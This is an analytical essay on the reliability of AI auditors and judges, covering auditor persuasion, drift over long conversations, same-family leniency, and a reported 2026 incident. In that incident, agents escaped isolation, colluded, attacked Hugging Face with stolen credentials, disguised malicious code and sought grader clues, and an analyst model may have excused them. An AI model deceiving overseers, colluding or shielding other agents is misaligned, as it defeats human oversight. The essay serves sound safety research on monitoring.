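The arguments in these experiments came from models that were following a script or defending a decision. Targets that try to deceive the auditor may be harder to audit. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, targets prompted to deceive led auditing methods to make confident but wrong guesses.

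### When the target is right

An auditor that never yields to an explanation will also hold on to its mistakes. In the bakery case, it would stand by its accusation even after the bookkeeper pointed out the different invoice numbers. The 150-case experiment couldn't show whether an auditor accepts a valid correction, because every decision the auditor reviewed lacked support. Its objections were therefore always right, and any approval counted as a failure.

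Several question-answering experiments tested both whether models abandon correct answers and whether they correct wrong ones. Kim and Khashabi chose a correct challenger whenever a model's first answer was wrong. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small models the unanimous answers of six simulated peers, without reasons. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, told small models only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested two small models with several styles of pushback, including emotional appeals and appeals to authority. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested correct answers with a user's wrong suggestion and wrong answers with a reference note containing evidence.

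| Experiment | Challenge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Khashabi, average of eight models | Another model's full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Qu and colleagues, four models together | Six peers who agree | 62.9% | 51.5% |
| Lee, Qwen3-4B with long replies | "Are you sure?" | 13.6% | 43.2% |
| *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* | Several styles of pushback | 41.8% and 43.1% | 12.5% and 14.0% |
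| Ma and colleagues, range over four models | Wrong suggestion; note with evidence | 17.1–73.6% | 53.7–64.1% |

The two columns aren't fully comparable, because the questions a model gets wrong tend to be harder. Even so, challenges that include reasons or evidence clearly correct many errors. Ma and colleagues also found that models relied less on the same note when a user presented it as a personal opinion, so an auditor might undervalue real evidence because it came from the target.

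Bare challenges have less consistent effects. For short factual answers, *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that bare challenges made models abandon correct answers, while neither challenges nor asking again led them to correct wrong ones. Lee found many corrections, but mainly when the model had room to reason. With replies limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2%, while the share of right answers it abandoned rose only from 8.4% to 13.6%.

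Two models with similar flip rates can respond to pushback in quite different ways. On Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. Under most of the challenges, 85–94% of the replies in which it showed its work ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without recalculating, and when a user stated the opposite view with some confidence, it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. An auditor should recheck the evidence when challenged, as Sonnet 4.6 did, but many audit findings have no calculation to redo.

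Lee gives a rule for when reconsidering improves a model's accuracy. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *k* the share of right answers the model abandons, and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects. Accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*, so reconsidering helps only if *a* is less than *c*/(*c* + *k*). With long replies, Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, which puts the threshold at about 76%. Its first answers were right 66% of the time, and pushback raised its accuracy by 5.7 points.

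An auditor with the same *c* and *k* whose findings were right 90% of the time would lose about 8 points. To break even, it would have to correct wrong findings at nine times the rate at which it abandoned right ones. The more accurate an auditor is, the more accuracy it can lose by letting a target argue back, unless it is also very good at telling sound explanations from unsound ones. The rule also treats all errors as equally bad. Before a model's release, withdrawing a correct finding may do more harm than keeping a false alarm that a person can check later.

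Making models harder to persuade doesn't solve this, because they usually become harder to correct as well. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models that readily adopted a user's wrong assertions also readily adopted right ones. Hussain and Nielbo tried six ways of helping models resist wrong peers. The strongest method from earlier work saved 7.9 points of correct MMLU answers but lost 15.3 points of useful corrections. The only method that improved both was asking the model to reason through the question before answering. The gains were 7.2 and 9.6 points, and they appeared only in subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer.

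These results make the effect of Strange Loop Canon's reminder harder to interpret, because it may have made the auditor more discerning or only more reluctant to approve anything. An experiment without valid explanations can't distinguish between the two. Lee tried a simpler instruction, telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, and found no measurable effect in either direction. Strange Loop Canon also proposes a stricter rule, under which an objection stands until the target supplies the missing evidence or the auditor explains why it no longer needs that evidence.

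An auditor can also learn from another agent's work without arguing with it. In *DeepFact* (2026), agents checked factual claims independently, then each one read another agent's output without talking to it, compared their verdicts, and made a final decision. These decisions were more accurate than the audited agent's, whether the auditor was the stronger or the weaker of the two. Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side comparisons overturned fewer right answers than their conversations did, but also corrected fewer wrong ones, about 56% instead of 66%. The gap between useful and harmful changes was still slightly wider in the comparisons, at 24.6 points against 21.1.

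## Does long exposure draw an auditor into the target's point of view?

Long exposure can probably draw an auditor into the target's point of view, but most of the evidence comes from models that weren't auditing anyone. In long conversations with each other, models sometimes lose their assigned roles, change their stated views and start to share habits of speech. The closest real case is an investigation from August 2026, where an AI analyst often adopted the perspective of the agents whose transcripts it read. The analyst never talked to the agents, so its behaviour is better evidence about judges than about auditors.

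### Drift without feelings

A language model chooses each word by calculating what is likely to follow its context, which is all the text it has available. When an audit begins, the auditor's context contains little besides its instructions. If the instructions are 1,000 words long and the target's replies average 200 words, after 30 replies the context contains six times as much text from the target as from the instructions.

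The auditor's own messages add to the effect. Suppose the bakery's bookkeeper calls the duplicate payment a "timing difference". The auditor, who is playing the owner, may repeat the phrase to keep the conversation natural. Once both sides are using it, the auditor is likely to use it in its notes and final report too. The phrase leaves out the question of whether the bookkeeper hid the payment, even though nobody has argued that the payment was harmless.

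*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* describes such a shift as a change in probabilities. Before a conversation, a model gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability *p*(*y* | *x*). After it has accumulated context *c*, the probability is *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*). The model itself does not change, so clearing the context restores the first probability. The shift may be justified, since *c* may contain evidence that ought to change the answer. It is capture when a fresh reader with the same evidence would have judged more accurately.

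People who work together for a long time develop rapport. In an AI auditor, rapport can refer to behaviors that a researcher could count, whether or not models have feelings: matching the target's tone, borrowing its terms, challenging it less often and accepting more of its explanations. It wouldn't carry over from one audit to the next unless someone passed on the auditor's notes, because a new copy remembers nothing of the last audit.

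Friendly messages are also poor evidence that an auditor has become lenient. Auditors play characters, and an auditor playing a business owner may learn more from a target in the role of bookkeeper by being friendly than by being hostile. The auditor that Anthropic used most in 2025 could think in private, so it could thank the target in one message while planning a trap for the next. The important test is whether the auditor's findings become less accurate as the conversation goes on.

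### What long conversations do to models

An AI agent can slip into the role of the agent it is talking to. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents, each with its own instructions and goals, negotiate hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts, with a smaller test on medical advice. In one conversation, an agent that was supposed to book a room for a customer began to talk like the hotel's agent and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

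Across more than 2,500 conversations, the failure rate ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the type of deal. Failures typically appeared after seven or more turns. Models that reason before answering failed in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% for other models, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference. A separate model identified the failures, and its labels matched human reviewers' labels in 91.1% of 150 sampled conversations.

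Customer agents lost their roles more often than sellers did. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training may have given the models more practice at speaking for a business. This is worrying for auditors, which often play the customer or user. Explicitly telling the agents to represent only the customer's interests reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them. Requiring structured replies at chosen points cut the failure rate to 9%. A Petri auditor already sends its messages through tool calls, which might offer some of the same protection, but this experiment didn't test Petri.

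About 93% of all the conversations still ended in a completed deal, and Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for role loss only among those, so checking only whether a deal was completed would have missed every failure they counted. A judge could fairly easily spot an auditor that started talking like a bookkeeper. The experiment didn't test for a failure that would be much harder to catch, in which the auditor keeps playing the owner but stops asking awkward questions.

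Changes in a model's opinions are closer to what an auditor would experience. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* compared the effects of talking and reading. In the talking condition, two models debated a moral dilemma or a safety question. In the reading condition, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure and then answered political questions. The researchers measured both the models' stated beliefs and the actions they chose in a task where each action implied a position. Four models took part in both conditions.

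| Model | Stated views changed after debate | Stated views changed after reading | Actions changed after debate | Actions changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% | 40.6% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 18.4% | 40.0% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 12.2% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 6.7% | 17.8% | 15.6% |

Every model changed more after debate. If the same is true of audits, the auditor is at greater risk of being swayed than the judge. But the two conditions used different questions, and the two models had initially disagreed on the safety questions they debated. The debating partner was also trying to win. Some of the difference therefore comes from argument, which can make models give up correct answers even in a short exchange.

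The reading results are better evidence of drift, because nobody was addressing the model or asking it to agree. All six models in that part of the study changed their stated views less when they searched for sources themselves than when they read the assigned texts. For GPT-5, the figures were 1.7% with searching and 13.5% with assigned texts. One possible reason is that a search turns up more than one point of view. If so, an auditor whose only source is the target would drift more than one that can also check logs or other records, but the study didn't test this.

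Longer exposure had mixed effects, and no single number of turns marks the point at which an auditor becomes unreliable. When one model spent two to ten rounds persuading another, the second model's stated views changed early and then settled, while its actions kept changing. If the same holds for an auditor, its questions could keep getting softer after its stated opinion of the target has settled. When models read between 5,000 and 80,000 tokens, longer texts generally produced larger shifts on conservative topics, but on progressive topics most of the shift came early.

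### Spiritual talk in the 2025 audits

One example of convergence came from audits. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported that some conversations drifted into gratitude, talk of cosmic unity and, eventually, near silence. It called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning a pattern that conversations kept falling into. Anthropic had not trained the models to do this. In automated behavioural tests, where the models had specific tasks or roles, they reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions.

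In one audit, a Claude-based auditor tried to get Claude Opus 4 to pursue rewards in dangerous ways. Early on, the target listed hidden servers and methods for moving cryptocurrency. By the middle, it was writing about the "profound beauty" of having understood the system, and it ended with short lines of Buddhist-sounding verse.

The 13% figure covers only the models under test, and the published excerpt contains only the target's side, so it is unclear whether the auditor encouraged the change, joined in or kept trying to bring the conversation back. In any of these cases, an audit of dangerous behaviour stops producing evidence about that behaviour once the conversation turns into poetry.

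Audits at the time generally lasted 32 turns, 16 from each side. Anthropic extended some to 100 turns, which revealed little more concerning behaviour but generally led to talk of spirituality and gratitude. Perhaps the target had no more faults to find, or the auditor had stopped looking for them in the later turns.

The same shift happened far more often when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other without a task. They turned to consciousness in 90–100% of conversations, and most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity or collective consciousness by turn 30. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before spiritual themes appeared. Being able to stop seems to have mattered, and a Petri auditor can stop at any time.

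These results no longer describe the newest models. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models, with copies of the model talking to each other. The bliss ending appeared in 32% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 and in none from the Claude 4.5 generation onwards. But the newer models still fell into loops. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended up exchanging single emoji in 66% and 57% of conversations, respectively. Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended in circular discussion of why they couldn't end.

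Newer models still tend to converge, but on different things. Anthropic notes that conversations without an outside objective lack direction. An auditor has an objective, so the newer figures probably overstate how often a current audit would end in a loop. Those figures also come from conversations between two copies of one model, so they can't separate the effect of a long conversation from the effect of a model talking to itself.

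### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were looking for clues about how a grader would score their work.

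Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI and published the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. No person could read that much in the time available, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

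Sol had taken part in the incident. It accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack and for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the fuller of METR's two datasets. Nearly all the rest came from an internal OpenAI research model. Sol was therefore reviewing some of its own runs and many more by another OpenAI model.

Sol read the transcripts in pieces, looking for one type of behaviour at a time, such as attempts to deceive people. It listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another analyst agent read the top-rated entries and a random sample, then wrote up the findings. The investigators read many of these write-ups and checked selected passages themselves. If Sol excused something and gave it a low rating, the investigators might never see it.

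METR found that Sol would "often uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent in the transcript. In the main example, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and described the code as temporary diagnostics. The analyst's write-up, which METR called "substantially misleading", did not clearly state that this was malicious and deceptive.

The investigators then asked another analyst agent to review the same behaviour. It replied that the first analyst might have overstated the problem, because the hacking agent had approval from the message board and, as far as it knew, the repository's owner might have approved too. But the "board" was just the other agents, who had no authority over Hugging Face, and the credentials were stolen. The second analyst was right that the board had approved, but it gave that approval as much weight as the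 hacking agents did.

Another case that METR includes is less clear. An agent preferred one way of loading code because it would look "less suspicious". An analyst said this wasn't very concerning, because the agent was trying to get past an automatic filter rather than fool a person. The analyst may well be right, and a charitable reading doesn't by itself show that the analyst was captured.

The softened account of the stolen-credentials case matters more than a single example usually would, because METR lists the case among the strongest known examples of agents trying to deceive people. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary published the next day, highlights the finding that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. That finding depends heavily on Sol's reading. OpenAI's researchers had the same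 impression, and their own monitoring had not yet found anything notable, but METR still couldn't rule out that its searches had missed stronger examples.

### Why did the analyst see things the agents' way?

The transcript contained the main facts of the stolen-credentials case, and METR's staff could see that the agent had been deceptive. So missing evidence doesn't explain the first analyst's account. Several other explanations remain, and more than one could be true.

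The simplest alternative explanation is poor judgement. Sol's analysts made many mistakes that had nothing to do with protecting anyone. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. One of METR's early searches for deception missed tampering that later analysis found. METR believes a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But random mistakes should sometimes make an agent look worse than it was, and both analysts in the main example leaned in the agent's favour.

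Sol may also be charitable to everyone. Developers train assistants to assume good intentions in the people they help, and an analyst could assume the same of any agent whose reasoning it reads. Better prompts improved Sol's results somewhat, which fits either a charitable default or poor judgement.

Drift could come from reading transcripts that include the agent's written reasoning, which gives its reasons for nearly everything it does, in its own words, sometimes for millions of tokens. METR worried that Sol's write-ups might exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, as well as excuse their deception. An analyst that had absorbed the agents' view of themselves would do both. METR didn't measure the exaggeration, so this is only a hint of drift. A direct test would give one analyst the whole transcript and another only the actions, then compare their accounts.

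Auditing a model from the same family could produce the same leniency, and researchers have measured some favouritism when models grade their own family's output. The investigation can't show whether that happened here, because METR reports no comparison with an analyst from another family. The only other analysis model it names is GPT-5.6 Terra, also from OpenAI, which sorted messages by topic. METR also doesn't compare how Sol treated its own 122 transcripts with how it treated the internal model's. If a Claude or Gemini model had read the same transcripts and been lenient about the same cases, family favouritism would be a much less likely explanation.

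Sol might also have shielded the agents on purpose. METR takes this possibility seriously because copies of Sol had worked with other agents on activity they knew was unwanted, and because reading about that cooperation might have made the analysts more likely to think of colluding. The investigators didn't notice Sol lying and had no specific evidence that either analyst had deliberately played down the stolen-credentials case. But they couldn't rule out deliberate deception, because they weren't confident they would have caught a lie.

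The transcripts may have been written to persuade. The agents wrongly believed that an AI grader would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, and they worked hard to make their solutions look legitimate. Text meant to persuade that grader might also have persuaded Sol. METR searched for agents shaping their written reasoning to fool the grader and found none, which is evidence against this explanation. But the search relied on Sol, which might have missed any transcript that had swayed it.

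A simpler version of this explanation doesn't require the agent to have been trying to fool graders. The agent that submitted the malicious code chose a dull description so that people at Hugging Face would overlook it. Sol read the same description, which could have misled it too, especially if it had thousands of pages to get through.

The investigation shows that an AI reader can take on an agent's point of view in real safety work without talking to it. Giving the transcript to a judge that never talked to the target therefore doesn't guarantee a detached reading. The investigation doesn't show how conversation affects an auditor, because Sol and the agents couldn't talk to each other.

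### When length helps the auditor

Long conversations give the auditor more chances to find something. In a test reported in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic gave each of several models a secret password and told it never to mention it, even in its private reasoning. An investigator agent, built on the same software as Anthropic's behavioural audits, then tried to extract the password. Anthropic ran 50 investigations on each model and recorded how long the password stayed secret. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but no model was "particularly robust over long conversations".

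This is direct evidence from an auditor that talked to a target, and here the longer conversation helped the auditor. The target's context fills up too. After dozens of questions about a password, the instruction to keep it secret is a small part of that context, and the target fails if it slips once.

Anthropic's test compared models rather than conversation lengths, so it doesn't show whether one long conversation is better than several short ones. Suppose the target has a 2% chance of revealing the password on each turn. The chance that it does so at least once in 100 turns is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Ten separate conversations of ten turns give the same chance, and each one starts with a fresh auditor. A long conversation does better only if the target becomes more likely to reveal the password as the conversation goes on. That could happen if the auditor learns from earlier answers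 or the target starts following its instructions less closely.

Some faults appear only in a long audit. A model might behave well for the first hour and become careless in the third. In such audits, the danger of drifting toward the target's view depends on what the auditor has to decide. An auditor that had picked up all of the target's habits of speech could still correctly report whether a password appears in the transcript. But deciding whether a bookkeeper meant to hide a payment takes interpretation, so the auditor could be swayed far more easily by the target's view.

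## Do models judge their own family more gently?

Models often judge their own text, or text from another model in their family, more leniently than other models do. The effect is usually small, and some models are harsher on their own text than on others'. Almost all of the evidence comes from judges that read finished text, not from auditors that talked to a target. This leniency matters in cases like the Hugging Face investigation, where an OpenAI model excused the conduct of other OpenAI agents and METR had no analyst from another model family to compare it with.

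### Why a raw gap proves little

A Claude judge might give Claude models better scores than it gives OpenAI models because it favours its own family, or because the Claude models behaved better. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher needs a second judge from another family, and both judges have to score both groups of models. The scores below are invented and run from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning worse behaviour.

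| | Target from family A | Target from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from family A | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Judge from family B | 5.0 | 6.5 |

The gap between a judge's scores for two targets is a misleading measure of favouritism because it also reflects how well each target behaved. Judge A scores its relative, target A, 2.5 points better than target B, while judge B scores its relative, target B, 1.5 points worse than target A. This makes judge A look strongly biased towards its relative and judge B look biased against its own. Comparing the judges on the same target removes the effect of the target's behaviour. Judge B is stricter than judge A by 1.5 points on target A and by 0.5 points on target B. If the judges differed only in strictness, those two figures would be equal. They differ by one point, and two same-family pairs contribute to that difference, so the average leniency is half a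 point per pair. The other two points of judge A's 2.5-point gap come from target A's better behaviour.

The contrast is an average, so judge A could account for the full point and judge B for none of it. It also doesn't show which judge is right. Judge A might correctly understand shorthand from a model in its own family that judge B mistakes for evasion, and only a target with a known fault could settle that. A fault that both judges miss doesn't show up in the table.

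### Leniency in a child-safety test

A regression can make the same contrast on a larger table. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used one to check its own judges. The benchmark has 500 prompts that test whether chatbots recognise risks to children. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judged the responses and were also among the models tested. Each judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and the regression treated a score of 1.7 or more as "unacceptable".

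The researchers first compared how often each judge failed each model, and saw no strong pattern of favouritism. They then fitted this model to the judges' individual decisions:

log-odds of "unacceptable" = α + β × (same family) + (judge effect) + (response-model effect)

The same-family term is 1 when the judge and the model that wrote the response belong to the same family, and 0 otherwise. The judge effect accounts for each judge's general strictness, and the response-model effect accounts for how badly each model did across all judges. β then measures any extra leniency that judges show toward models in their own family.

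Across 7,489 decisions, β was −0.350, with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹. Since e^−0.35 is about 0.70, a related judge's odds of calling a response unacceptable were about 30% lower than an unrelated judge's. This would reduce a 50% chance of flagging a response to about 41%, and a 10% chance to about 7%.

That was not enough to change the benchmark's conclusions. GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate, at 58%, even though it was on the panel. Opus 4.6, whose own scores made up 70% of the panel's weighted verdict, remained a low-failure model when Krishna-Kumar and colleagues removed it from the panel.

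In this regression, "same family" means the same model. The regression covers responses from the three judges, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2, so the only responses from each judge's family were its own. The result is good evidence that these models go easier on their own text, but it doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 would do the same for another Claude model. It also combines the three judges into one figure, so it can't show whether all of them were lenient.

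### Relatives who are not the judge

In most of Anthropic's audits, the judge and the target are different Claude models, so the more relevant question is whether a judge favours other models from its own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge evaluated text it had written itself. Judges from every family compared responses from each pair of families on 194 prompts, with the responses shown in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

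In the table below, support is the share of comparisons that a family's answers won, with ties counted as half. The raw gap is how much more support a judge gave its own family than other families. The last column compares different judges on the same answers.

| Family | Raw gap (points) | Support from its own family's judge | Support from the other three judges | Same-family lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
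| Qwen | 16.0 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 5.7 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Llama | 5.6 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Yi | −0.4 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

Qwen and Yi favoured their relatives equally, but the raw gap makes Qwen look badly biased and Yi look fair. Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four families' and Yi's were the weakest, so differences in quality exaggerated Qwen's bias and hid Yi's. The raw gap had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' overall ability.

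The average same-family lift was 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. Two annotators who didn't know which model had written what agreed on 266 comparisons. Adding their verdicts to the analysis barely changed the effect, so human opinion didn't explain it. But without Qwen as a judge, the average falls to 3.7 points.

The true preference may also be larger than 6.7 points. In 55.4% of cases, the judges picked a different winner when the two answers swapped places. Awuni and colleagues counted these cases as ties, which removes the effect of position but also any family preference in those pairs. Among the consistent pairs, the lift was 21.1 points, though the researchers warn against treating that as a corrected figure because the more consistent judges contribute more of those pairs. All four families date from 2024, and current judges might be more consistent and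 either more or less partial to their own family.

In a study of customer complaints, model judges didn't favor other models from their own family. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, had seven models handle complaints from a simulated customer, then had four judges read the dialogues and score how fairly the agent had treated the customer. They standardized each judge's scores and subtracted the other three judges' average for the same dialogue. Every judge favored itself most, by 0.09 standard deviations for GPT-5, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.19 for Qwen3-32B and 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B.

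GPT-5 did not show the same favour to other OpenAI models. It scored GPT-4o about the same as the other judges did, and GPT-4o mini 0.12 standard deviations lower. These preferences are relative, so a judge that favours one agent must mark down another, but that agent didn't have to be an OpenAI model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro favoured a model from outside its own family, rating GPT-5's dialogues almost as favourably as its own (0.13). The model rankings held despite these preferences. All four judges ranked GPT-5 first, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranked itself second.

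GPT-5 was gentler with some OpenAI models than with others. This weakens the defence that a judge's leniency towards its own family wouldn't change how the models in that family rank against each other. If a Claude judge behaves the same way, it could move one Claude model past another.

### Some models are harder on themselves

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered more models than any of the other studies and found no consistent bias across models for or against their own answers. The researchers collected answers from 20 models to 100 everyday questions and had two outside models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade every answer out of 10. Answers counted as equally good if their grades were within a quarter of a point. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one twice, with the order swapped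 the second time. To measure bias, the researchers counted how often a model picked its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it picked a given answer both times when neither was its own.

Of 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed little or no difference. More capable models were not reliably fairer. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked itself in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked itself in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%.

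Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to correct for a judge's general taste for a certain style, but it corrects for indecision instead. Each pair of outside answers is counted twice, with each answer taking a turn as the target. A judge with firm tastes chooses the same answer both times, so it picks the target once out of two, whatever its tastes are. A model that likes bullet points and writes in bullet points will therefore appear to favour itself. Similarly, Sonnet 4.5 may have seemed modest only because GPT-5 and Gemini liked its answers better than it did.

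Because this bias varies between models, a developer choosing a judge can't assume that its own model is lenient with itself, or that it isn't, without testing it. Yang and colleagues also found that a more structured prompt reduced the bias. When they had judges pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority, the bias of the most biased models fell by an average of 31.5%.

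### The study that found nothing

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested for family preference and found none. Their judges scored answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The answers came from Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen3 and Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. For each question, the researchers measured how far a judge's score for one answer was above or below that judge's average for the three answers. They subtracted the same figure for human raters, and then the average for judges from outside the answering model's family.

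The preferences that remained were +0.028 standard deviations for Sarvam-M, −0.035 for Qwen3 and −0.008 for Llama. None was distinguishable from chance (the smallest p-value was 0.58), and all three were well below the smallest self-preference in the complaint study.

A difference in method doesn't explain the disagreement. The human score adds no extra safeguard, because it enters both sides of the final subtraction and cancels out. This leaves a related judge's score minus the unrelated judges' scores for the same answer, which is essentially what Ng and colleagues calculated.

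The quality of the judging is a more plausible explanation. On these health questions, the unmodified judges' scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human scores and 0.18 with one another. A small bias towards a judge's own model family is hard to detect when scores are mostly noise. In the complaint study, by contrast, judges' scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.75 or better, and the judges broadly agreed on the agents' ranking.

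The choice of models could matter just as much. Three models drawn from Yang and colleagues' list of 20 could easily include one that favours itself, one that doesn't and one that is biased against itself. Most of the judges in the health study were also adapted versions of open models, including Sarvam-M, and the researchers had trained several on human ratings, which might have weakened a family preference. Mukherjee and colleagues report no confidence intervals for these estimates, so it is unclear how large a preference they could have missed. Their result does show that not every model visibly favours its family on every task.

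### Why would a judge favour its relatives?

One proposed cause of this favouritism is that models recognise familiar text. Yang and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which models could identify their own text and also preferred it. But a model that recognises its own habits could also judge them more harshly. The judges in Awuni and colleagues' experiment favoured text they hadn't written, so recognition could explain their preference only if they recognised a family style. A measure of broad similarity in style and meaning didn't predict their choices, although it could have missed surface habits such as lists and formatting.

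Familiarity is a simpler explanation, and it doesn't require the judge to recognize the author. A language model assigns a probability to each token it reads, and text it predicts easily has low perplexity. In the same experiment, the typical probability that judges gave a token was about 50% in answers from a related model and about 25% in other answers. When the researchers controlled for this difference in their regression, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

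That doesn't mean familiarity causes 61% of the preference. Training might teach a model family both to write in a certain way and to value that kind of writing, in which case predictability would accompany the preference without causing it. The researchers also measured only the first 400 characters of each answer. As a better experiment, they suggest varying how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality fixed. If familiarity is the cause, the bakery target's remark that duplicates get cleared up at the end of the month could sound more reasonable to a related judge because that judge might have written the same sentence.

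Related models might also understand each other better, which would make a related judge more accurate rather than more lenient. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested something close to this, using pairs of models trained together. One model in each pair describes another model's internal activity in English, and its partner turns the description back into numbers. For the pair built on Qwen, a reader from an unrelated pair was no worse than the trained partner at using the descriptions to tell true accounts from similar false ones, which suggests the partners hadn't developed a private code. For the pair built on Gemma, the partner had an advantage when the accounts appeared in their original wording. This is mostly a null result about understanding, and it doesn't measure leniency.

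The third proposed cause is a sign, accurate or not, that the model wrote what it is judging. In Nikeghbal and colleagues' persuasion experiment, models gave up correct answers somewhat more often when told that they had written the opposing argument. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) studied a situation closer to auditing, in which models checked code and other agent actions for errors and risks. The models let more bad actions pass when the action appeared as their own previous turn in the conversation than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Telling a model that the action was its own did not produce the effect by itself.

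Petri mostly avoids this arrangement, because the target's words don't appear in the judge's or auditor's own earlier turns. An agent that does a task and then checks its work in the same session lacks this protection.

### Anthropic's label test

Anthropic tests its models for favouritism by having them judge a transcript, telling them that Claude wrote it, and checking whether they score it more leniently. In earlier results, the effect was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for the strongest models. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more lenient. It was not the judge in its own audit, so the finding matters more for later audits that might use it as a judge.

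A shift of 0.2 points could affect how a company ranks models by their averages over thousands of sessions, especially if most sessions go well and the averages are close together. It would not hide an obvious lie in a single transcript.

The main objection to the test is that it measures only the effect of the label. Suppose a fair reader would give a transcript a 5 for deception, but a Claude judge finds the target's reasoning natural and gives it a 4 without the label and a 3.9 with it. The test would show a bias of 0.1, even though the judge is 1.1 points too lenient. Anything the judge and the target share, such as a habit of reasoning or a standard of honesty, affects both scores and cancels out when they are subtracted. The label would also be redundant if the judge could recognise Claude's writing without it.

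Published results give this objection some support. The judge prompt in Krishna-Kumar and colleagues' paper shows the response without naming its author, and their judges were still lenient toward their own responses, so a label test might have missed the bias. *Self-Attribution Bias* also supports the objection, since its monitors were lenient toward their own actions without a label, and a label had little effect on them.

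Anthropic still uses a Claude model as the judge, which suggests it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The label test is worth keeping because a large effect would be a clear warning, but a small effect would be little evidence about shared reasoning. To test for shared reasoning, judges from at least two model families would need to score the same transcripts from at least two families of targets, as in the invented table.

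### From judges to auditors

None of these experiments measured whether an auditor asks easier questions of a model from its own family. An auditor's questions shape the conversation, whereas a judge only answers a fixed question about an existing text. If leniency does carry over from judging to auditing, it could build up over an audit. Suppose an auditor from a different family has an 80% chance of pressing on each time the target offers an excuse, and the audit succeeds only if the auditor presses on five times in a row. The audit then succeeds 33% of the time. If being from the same family reduced the odds of pressing on by 30% each time, about the size of the effect in the child-safety test, the success rate would fall to 22%. But unlike a judge, an auditor can rewind and try again, which gives it chances to recover.

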